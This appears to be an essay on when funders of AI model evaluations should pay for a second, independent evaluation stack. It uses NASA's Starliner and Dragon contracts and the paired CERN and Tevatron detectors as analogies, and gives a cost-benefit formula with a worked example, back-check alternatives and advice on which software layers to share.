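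Standby software can break without anyone noticing, because nobody depends on its results. Suppose a standby harness has a 50% chance of breaking within a year, perhaps because a model company changes its service, and is equally likely to break at any time. If someone tests and repairs it once a year, it will be broken about 28% of the time, compared with about 3% if they do so every month. A funder who pays for a standby provider should therefore also pay for frequent tests, ideally on a newly released model.

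A plan for switching providers also needs to be tested. Trainy, which offered a replacement for Neptune, let Neptune's customers send data from each training run to both products and compare the records before switching. Trainy wanted their business, but the approach is sensible. METR did something similar when it ran the same models under Vivaria and Inspect.

The plan also has to fit the notice that users are likely to get. A four-month move would be fast enough for OpenAI's Evals but too slow for Neptune. Users of Papers with Code who received no warning were left with only what they had already copied. Exporting records every month takes little effort and protects against this kind of loss. It may be the only precaution needed for a tool with open code, public tasks and several competitors.

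Using a second provider continuously is easier to justify when a delay would do serious harm. If a developer plans to release a model in three weeks and its only outside evaluator closes, even a good plan for switching to another evaluator will probably be too slow.

### NASA's two spacecraft

After the space shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft to send astronauts to the International Space Station. In September 2014, it chose two American companies to do the same job. Boeing's contract was worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX's up to $2.6 billion.

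A single contract would have cost billions of dollars less, but NASA would have had to pick the right company in 2014. It could easily have chosen Boeing, which had decades of experience with human spaceflight, while SpaceX had never carried a person.

In December 2019, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft made its first test flight, without a crew, and failed to reach the station because a fault in its timing software made it use too much fuel. SpaceX's Dragon took its first astronauts to the station in May 2020 and then began regular flights. Starliner reached the station without a crew in 2022. In June 2024, it carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a visit that NASA expected to last about eight days.

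On the way, Starliner leaked helium and several of its thrusters failed. NASA studied the problem for weeks and decided in August that the astronauts should not return in Starliner. The capsule came back empty in September and landed safely. Later that month, a Dragon took off for the station with two of its four seats empty. Wilmore and Williams came home in it in March 2025, after about nine months in space.

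Starliner's safe landing suggests that the astronauts might have survived the trip, but because NASA also had Dragon, it didn't have to take that risk. Similarly, if a government had a second AI evaluator, officials could reject a report from the first that looked doubtful and still have outside evidence when deciding on a model's release.

Dragon could help because SpaceX was already flying it. SpaceX had a trained workforce and a flight on the schedule, and NASA only had to remove two astronauts from that flight to make room. Even so, Wilmore and Williams waited months for the capsule to complete its normal stay at the station. A company with a promising design but no recent flights couldn't have offered them seats in time.

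Starliner, however, was not ready to back up Dragon. When the astronauts came home, more than ten years after the contracts began, NASA still hadn't approved Starliner for regular crewed flights, so a serious fault in Dragon would have left NASA with no other American spacecraft for its crews. A funder should therefore count as backups only the evaluators that have recently completed the kind of test it needs, not every organisation with a grant to develop one.

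The comparison with AI evaluation fails in two ways. NASA's engineers could see that thrusters had stopped working, while a wrong test score can look like a correct one. A seat on Dragon also did the same job as a seat on Starliner, but if an evaluator closes, its replacement may use different tasks or settings, and readers may be unable to compare the new scores with the old ones.

NASA's Starliner contract with Boeing had a fixed price, so Boeing had to absorb about $2 billion of losses when the project ran late and over budget. A nonprofit evaluator couldn't absorb losses nearly that large relative to its size, so its funders would have to pay more or let it close.

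NASA controlled the American side of the International Space Station and could give both of its contractors' spacecraft permission to dock. A philanthropic funder that supports two evaluators has no such control over an AI developer's models. The developer could shut out both evaluators at once by ending early access for outsiders.

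## When a second stack is worth its price

A second stack can catch errors and keep work going if the first provider fails. A funder can put a rough value on both and compare the total with the cost:

yearly benefit = N × q × d × r × L + h × G × c

The first term covers errors. N is the number of major evaluations per year, meaning those that could change a decision such as whether to release a model. The first stack gets each one materially wrong with probability q, and the second stack reveals the error with probability d. r is the probability that someone then works out which result is right in time to act on it, and L is the average loss that a timely correction prevents.

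The second term accounts for continuity. h is the chance of losing the first provider in a given year, G is the cost of the resulting gap, and c is the share of the gap the second provider could fill. The funder then subtracts the cost of running the second stack and of investigating false alarms.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the first stack handles ten major evaluations a year and gets 5% of them materially wrong, or one every two years. The second stack reveals 66% of these errors, as in the earlier example where both stacks struggle with the same hard inputs. People resolve 70% of the disputes in time, and each correction averts a $20 million loss. There is also a 10% chance each year of losing the first provider, which would leave a gap costing $5 million. The second provider could cover 80% of that gap.

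- Errors: 10 × 0.05 × 0.66 × 0.7 × $20 million = $4.62 million
- Continuity: 0.1 × $5 million × 0.8 = $0.40 million

The benefits total about $5.0 million a year. Suppose staff, computing and a share of the original building work cost $3.0 million a year. Suppose also that two disagreements a year are false alarms or differences in settings, and that each costs $250,000 in staff time and delay. The second stack then costs $3.5 million a year, about $1.5 million less than the value of its benefits.

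L is easy to misjudge because it is an average over many wrong results, most of which would do little harm. If one wrong result in 50 led to $1 billion of damage and the others to none, L would be $20 million. L should also include losses from false alarms, such as when a faulty test delays a safe model. If the people deciding on a release would ignore the result, L is zero.

With the other inputs unchanged, the second stack breaks even when L is about $13.4 million. Because the formula multiplies N, q, d, r and L together, any one of them can fall by about a third (d, for example, to 0.44) before the benefit drops below the cost. If d were only 0.2, perhaps because both stacks used the same answer keys and grader, the benefit would be $1.8 million, about half the cost.

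Several modest mistakes in the inputs can distort the estimate more than one large mistake. If q, d, r and L were each 30% lower than assumed, the value of catching errors would drop from $4.6 million to $1.1 million. If each were 30% higher, it would rise to $13.2 million. A surplus of $1.5 million therefore means little until the funder has also tried pessimistic inputs.

Continuity provides only 8% of the benefit here. Continuity alone would justify the cost of the second stack only if the stack prevented a gap costing about $44 million. A funder who mainly fears losing a provider would probably do better with a tested plan for switching providers, unless a delay would be very expensive.

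The formula also leaves out the risk that a new evaluator brings. If the yearly chance of a serious breach is 2%, as used earlier, a breach costing $50 million would reduce the surplus by an average of $1 million a year.

### Checking a sample instead

A second stack can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor choice if something cheaper does nearly as well. Suppose that, for $1 million a year, a separate evaluator rechecks three of the ten evaluations using its own scoring code. This would be as good at revealing errors as the second stack, and people would resolve disputes just as often, but the evaluator couldn't take over if the first provider closed.

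If the evaluator picks the three results at random, it covers 30% of the expected losses from errors. If it picks results close to a decision threshold, it might cover 60%.

| Option | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-check of three random evaluations | $1.4 million | $1.0 million | $0.4 million |
| Back-check of three high-stakes evaluations | $2.8 million | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |
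| Full second stack | $5.0 million | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |

Moving from either back-check to the second stack would add about $2.5 million of cost. The move is worth making from the random back-check, where it would add $3.6 million of benefit, but not from the high-stakes back-check, where it would add about $2.2 million. The high-stakes comparison breaks even when the three chosen evaluations account for about 55% of the expected losses.

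It's hard to know whether anyone can reliably choose the right results to check. Results near a threshold are easy to spot, but a bug might make a dangerous model look far below the threshold, and then nobody would pick that result for checking. Some of the results to check should therefore be chosen at random.

Another option is to cover all ten evaluations but recheck only some answers in each. If a scoring fault affects 5% of answers, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one affected answer. If it affects one answer in 1,000, the chance is 5%. This approach suits common scoring errors, but it would probably have missed the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

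Exact repeats can also be hard to arrange even with enough funding, because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, a developer may be unable to share confidential techniques or infrastructure securely. A back-check has the same problem, but on fewer tests. Back-checks might also make the first evaluator more careful, which would lower q, but the Gujarat trial couldn't isolate that effect.

*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes some checks that take even less work. Before particle physicists trust an analysis that finds no new particle, they confirm that it can find a well-known one. An evaluator could similarly include an older model with well-established results in every round of tests. Physicists also sometimes add a secret number to a measurement and remove it only after settling the analysis, so that nobody can steer the result towards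 an expected value. An evaluator could hide the models' names until its analysis is final.

### One funder's decision

These calculations show whether a second stack should exist, whoever pays for it. A single funder must also consider what its own grant would change. In the worked example, each dollar spent on the second stack produces about $1.43 of benefit. If another funder would respond by cutting its own contribution by 60% of the grant and spending that money on something worth $1.00 per dollar, the funging formula gives an effect of $1.17 per dollar. A funder whose best alternative is worth $1.30 per dollar should then decline. It should fund the stack only if it expects the cut to be less than about 30% of the grant.

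Two such funders could also face the giver's dilemma described earlier. If each waits for the other to pay, nobody builds the second stack, even when it is worth the money. When d = 0.2, each dollar spent on the stack buys only 51 cents of benefit, so funding it is a mistake. Displacement makes that mistake less costly because some of the money moves to a better use.

### One accelerator and two detectors

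A funder can also duplicate only part of a stack. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, share one accelerator but study its collisions in separate teams with separate detectors. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* explains that the accelerator makes particle beams collide at four points around a ring. The two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, each surround one of these points.

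A second detector costs much less than a second accelerator. CERN's table of construction costs lists 4.98 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator and its associated areas, including staff, and 1.36 billion for CERN's share of the detectors. Other contributors paid for the rest of the detectors, so the real gap is smaller. CERN's *Cost comparisons* puts the materials for either ATLAS or CMS at about one year's budget for a large Formula 1 team.

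*Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider* (Grannis and Montgomery, 2023) describes how differently the ATLAS and CMS teams built their detectors. ATLAS uses large external magnets to measure muons, heavier relatives of the electron, and tracks particles with thin straw-shaped tubes as well as silicon. CMS has one large, powerful magnet, an all-silicon tracker and crystals that measure energy. The two detectors nevertheless perform about equally well.

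In July 2012, both teams announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson. A defect in only one design couldn't have produced both signals. The teams had also kept their results confidential until then, according to Popular Science's *Hello, Higgs Boson* (2012), so it was harder for one to influence the other.

The teams share a lot of software, however. *Strategic Plan for a Scientific Software Innovation Institute (S2I2)* (2017) lists ROOT, a data analysis program, and Geant4, which simulates detectors, among the tools they share, along with a worldwide computing grid. Files in ROOT's format fill about 80% of both experiments' data storage, according to *HL-LHC Computing Review* (2020). But most of the software that selects collisions and reconstructs what happened in them is specific to one experiment.

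In *Software Challenges For HL-LHC Data Analysis* (2020), ROOT's developers argue that common software prevented needless duplication and saved each experiment from paying separately for maintenance. They have an interest in this argument, but they also say that many of ROOT's recent advances came from comparing it with alternatives, so even a successful shared tool can benefit from rivals.

### What sharing costs

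ATLAS and CMS have published an unusually clear account of how their shared methods limit the value of having two experiments. *Combination of measurements of the top quark mass* (ATLAS and CMS Collaborations, 2024) combines 15 measurements of the mass of the top quark, a heavy particle. The collaborations sorted the possible errors into 25 categories. Three applied to only one experiment, and for the other 22 they judged how strongly the errors were correlated between the two experiments.

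They treated ten categories as uncorrelated. One was the calibration of electrons and muons, for which the experiments use different data, detectors and algorithms. No category got a correlation of 1. Seven got 0.5, and five got 0.85, mostly because both experiments rely on similar simulations.

The combined result has an uncertainty of 0.33 GeV, a unit of particle mass, compared with about 0.48 for ATLAS alone and 0.41 for CMS alone. The gain varied by source of uncertainty. The uncertainty from electrons and muons fell to 0.05, from 0.08 in ATLAS and 0.07 in CMS. For the simulated energy of certain sprays of particles, one of the strongly correlated categories, the combined uncertainty was 0.18, no better than ATLAS's own 0.17. This was the largest remaining source of uncertainty.

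The correlations were expert judgements, so the collaborations varied them to test their effect. The mass estimate changed by only about 0.03 GeV at most. Evaluators could make the same kind of list for two AI stacks before anybody pays for the second. Their results would probably depend more on their judgements, because they have much less experience of how their tools fail.

Shared software can also contain an ordinary bug. The LHC Top Working Group (2020) compared ATLAS and CMS simulations and noted that one version of Pythia, a collision simulator both experiments use, had a bug that affected top quarks. A later version fixed it, but CMS's software didn't yet include the version ATLAS was using, so the group had no common version for its comparison. Using different versions offers some protection against a bug in one of them but makes the results harder to compare.

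### Settling disagreements

Physicists also have long experience of disputes between two teams, which helps in judging r. Grannis and Montgomery describe several from the Tevatron, an American collider that closed in 2011 and had two general-purpose detectors, CDF and DØ. Both authors worked on DØ, and they picked cases that illustrate the value of a second detector, so we can't tell from them how often disputes end well.

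Some disagreements between CDF and DØ ended quickly. In 2011, CDF reported signs of an unexpected particle. DØ followed CDF's procedure closely, found nothing and published its result the same year. Other disagreements took much longer to resolve. DØ announced a particle called the Ωb in 2008, and in 2009 CDF reported a clearly different mass for it. A third experiment later agreed with CDF. In 2015, DØ conceded that physicists should disregard its result, although it had never found the mistake.

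In 2023, Grannis and Montgomery still considered several disputes unresolved. DØ had reported another new particle that four other experiments couldn't find. It had also measured an unexpected imbalance between types of muon pair, which CDF couldn't check because its equipment couldn't control the relevant errors the same way.

An AI developer about to release a model won't wait seven years for an answer, so the 0.7 in the worked example is probably too high unless the evaluators prepare for disagreements in advance. It may also be hard to have a high d and a high r together, because using a different method reveals more of the first team's errors but makes disagreements take longer to explain. A second evaluator could reduce this problem by repeating the first one's analysis before trying its own.

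Competition between the two Tevatron teams had another benefit that the formula leaves out. CDF was better equipped to measure how a certain particle switches between two forms, but DØ published a rough result first. CDF then published a more precise one, and Grannis and Montgomery think the competition prompted CDF to finish. Competition might also prompt a slow AI evaluator to finish, but hurrying might lead to more mistakes.

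### Which layers to share

For AI evaluation, a sensible compromise is for the two stacks to share the parts that are expensive to maintain and fail visibly, but to use separate versions of the parts that can produce a wrong but believable result.

| Layer | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to models and management of runs | Share | Upkeep never ends, and users notice most breakages |
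| File formats and logs | Share | Each team can rescore the other's runs |
| Scaffold | Share one, and add others for important results | A common scaffold allows comparison, but scores depend on it |
| Scoring | Separate | A scoring error can look like a real result |
| Analysis | Separate | Repeating it costs little once the data exist |
| Task design | Separate where stakes are high | A wrong answer key misleads everyone who uses it |
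| Isolation checks | Separate | Someone who misunderstood the settings may misread the check too |

The analogy with CERN is weakest for tasks. CERN's shared accelerator supplies the collisions that both teams study, much as a developer supplies the model that two evaluators test. Tasks are more like part of the detector, which suggests that evaluators should write their own. But good tasks are expensive, especially if people have to be timed doing them, and few funders could pay for two complete sets. They may only be able to afford a small second set for the most dangerous abilities.

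Shared logs make the separate layers much cheaper. Any harness can produce the run records that Masters and colleagues propose, and people can read them without the original software, so a second team can test its own scorer on old runs before paying for new ones.

Sharing a scaffold is riskier. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a set of software tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another. They also argue that such effects don't average out as more benchmarks are added. A funder who pays for ten new task sets but only one scaffold could still get a misleading picture of what a model can do.

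Suppose that sharing these layers cuts the cost of the second stack from $3.5 million to $2.0 million a year. Suppose it also lowers d from 0.66 to 0.55, because some faults now affect both stacks, and c from 0.8 to 0.5, because losing the shared software would disrupt both providers. The benefit is then $4.1 million and the surplus is $2.1 million, which is more than the surplus from either the full second stack or the high-stakes back-check. If sharing lowered d below about 0.5, the back-check would be better.

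### When there is money for only one

The Electron-Ion Collider, under construction in New York State, has room for two detectors, but *Overview on Efforts for a Second Detector at the Electron-Ion Collider (EIC)* (Kim, 2025) explains that the current project includes only one. *Science Requirements and Detector Concepts for the Electron-Ion Collider* (2021) recommends building both, because a discovery usually convinces scientists only when two different experiments agree. The second detector could also observe particles that the first would miss.

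According to Grannis and Montgomery, the expected budget could barely cover one detector. The decision on a second was put off, partly in the hope that a delay would make it easier to raise money and develop different technology. Grannis and Montgomery still think it highly desirable for the two detectors to run at the same time for much of the collider's life, even if one starts later.

An AI safety funder with money for only one stack can, at little cost, keep a second one possible by requiring open file formats, saved records and a written specification as conditions of the first grant. A later team could then check old results as well as new ones.

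Adding a second team can also leave less for the first when they share a scarce resource. *ILC Reference Design Report Volume 4* (2007) describes a design for a proposed linear collider in which two detectors take turns using one beam, so each would collect less data than it could alone. Two evaluators who share a week of access to an unreleased model face the same problem. A funder deciding whether to add the second evaluator should take into account the time the first would lose.

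### Inputs nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured q, d, r or L for evaluations of leading AI models. Bug reports from harness users suggest that scoring errors are common, but they don't show how often an error changes an important conclusion. Researchers have measured joint failures among student programs and among language models answering questions, but neither set of measurements gives a value of d for two complete stacks. METR's comparison of two harnesses comes closer, but the same organisation ran both on the same tasks.

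The evidence for r is mostly anecdotal. To estimate L, somebody would have to find out what decision-makers would have done with a different result. A few purchases and closures of research tools don't give a reliable value for h. The rate of false alarms is just as uncertain, although any two evaluators could start recording it now.

Random back-checks can measure q, but slowly. If a funder checked all ten evaluations every year and found no material errors in three years, q could still be nearly 10%. Several evaluators could learn faster by pooling their results, if they agreed on what counts as a material error.

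### Tests for a funder

Until better figures exist, a funder can judge the stakes by asking the people who use the results to name a decision that a wrong result would change. If they can't, L is probably close to zero, and even a very good second stack would achieve little.

The easiest way to judge correlation is to list everything the two stacks would share, including tasks, answer keys, graders, software libraries and the AI tools that helped write the code. The funder can then give the second team a set of saved runs in which reviewers have already found scoring errors, without saying where the errors are. In the worked example, a team that finds fewer than about 44% of the errors isn't worth its cost. The test will overestimate the second team's value if the errors were easy to find.

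If the purpose of a second stack is to keep work going when the first fails, the funder can ask the first stack's users to spend a few days trying to move one test to another tool. If they succeed, a second provider adds little protection. If they fail because nobody kept the right records, better records cost less than a new provider.

Before making a grant, the funder should also ask who will resolve disagreements between the two teams. That person needs access to both teams' logs, enough time before the release decision and no stake in which team is right. If the teams can't agree on someone, r is likely to be low, and two conflicting scores may let a developer choose the one it prefers.

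Finally, the funder should work out the cost of cheaper checks, such as testing a sandbox's connection, reporting crashed runs beside the score, grading some answers by hand and repeating the results closest to a threshold. It should pay for a second stack only if the extra benefit over the best of these checks exceeds the extra cost. If the funder can't tell whether it does, it can pay for a year of back-checks and use the results to revise q and d before committing to anything longer.
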